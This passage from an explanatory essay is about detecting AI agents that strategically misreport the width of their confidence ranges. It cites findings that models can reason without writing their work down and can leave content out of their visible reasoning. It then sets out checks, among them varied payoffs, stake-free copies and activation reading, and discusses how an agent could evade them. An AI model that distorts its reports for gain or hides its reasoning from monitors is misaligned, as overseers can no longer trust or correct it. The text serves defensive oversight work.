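In March 2026, OpenAI still found it reassuring that models had little control over what their reasoning showed (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*). By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news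 report on the institute's tests, without written working GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though the institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

Adding 13 hours to each end of a range is far easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. An agent could do it without writing anything down, so an overseer shouldn't treat clean written reasoning as a sign that the range is honest.

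### Matching the check to the cause

The table shows what each check should find if a wrong width has a single cause.

| Check | Poor self-knowledge | Habit | Strategic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the payoffs | Width stays the same | Width stays the same | Width follows the agent's own payoff |
| Ask for several nominal levels | Widths fit together | Widths may barely change | Only the level that matters may be off |
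| Ask copies with no stake | Same wrong width | Same wrong width | Different width |
| Watch the agent's actions | Fit the range, if the agent acts on its belief | May contradict the range under every payoff | Contradict it more when there is something to gain |
| Read the activations | Internal signal is wrong too | Constant gap | Gap changes with the payoff |

Only changing the payoff, or removing it in the copies, separates strategy from poor self-knowledge and habit. The remaining checks mostly help to tell those two apart, and they are worth running when the interval's width doesn't change. An agent with poor self-knowledge needs better information or practice with feedback, while one with a habit may already know enough and need only a different answer format.

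An agent could escape the payoff test by distorting its range in the same way every time, including on questions that don't matter to it. But the overseer can correct a constant distortion, so the agent would gain nothing unless it also garbled its estimates. To benefit from reporting the wrong width, it has to distort its range only on the jobs it cares about. Randomly assigning payoffs on real jobs is therefore the most valuable version of the test, even though it requires extra jobs.
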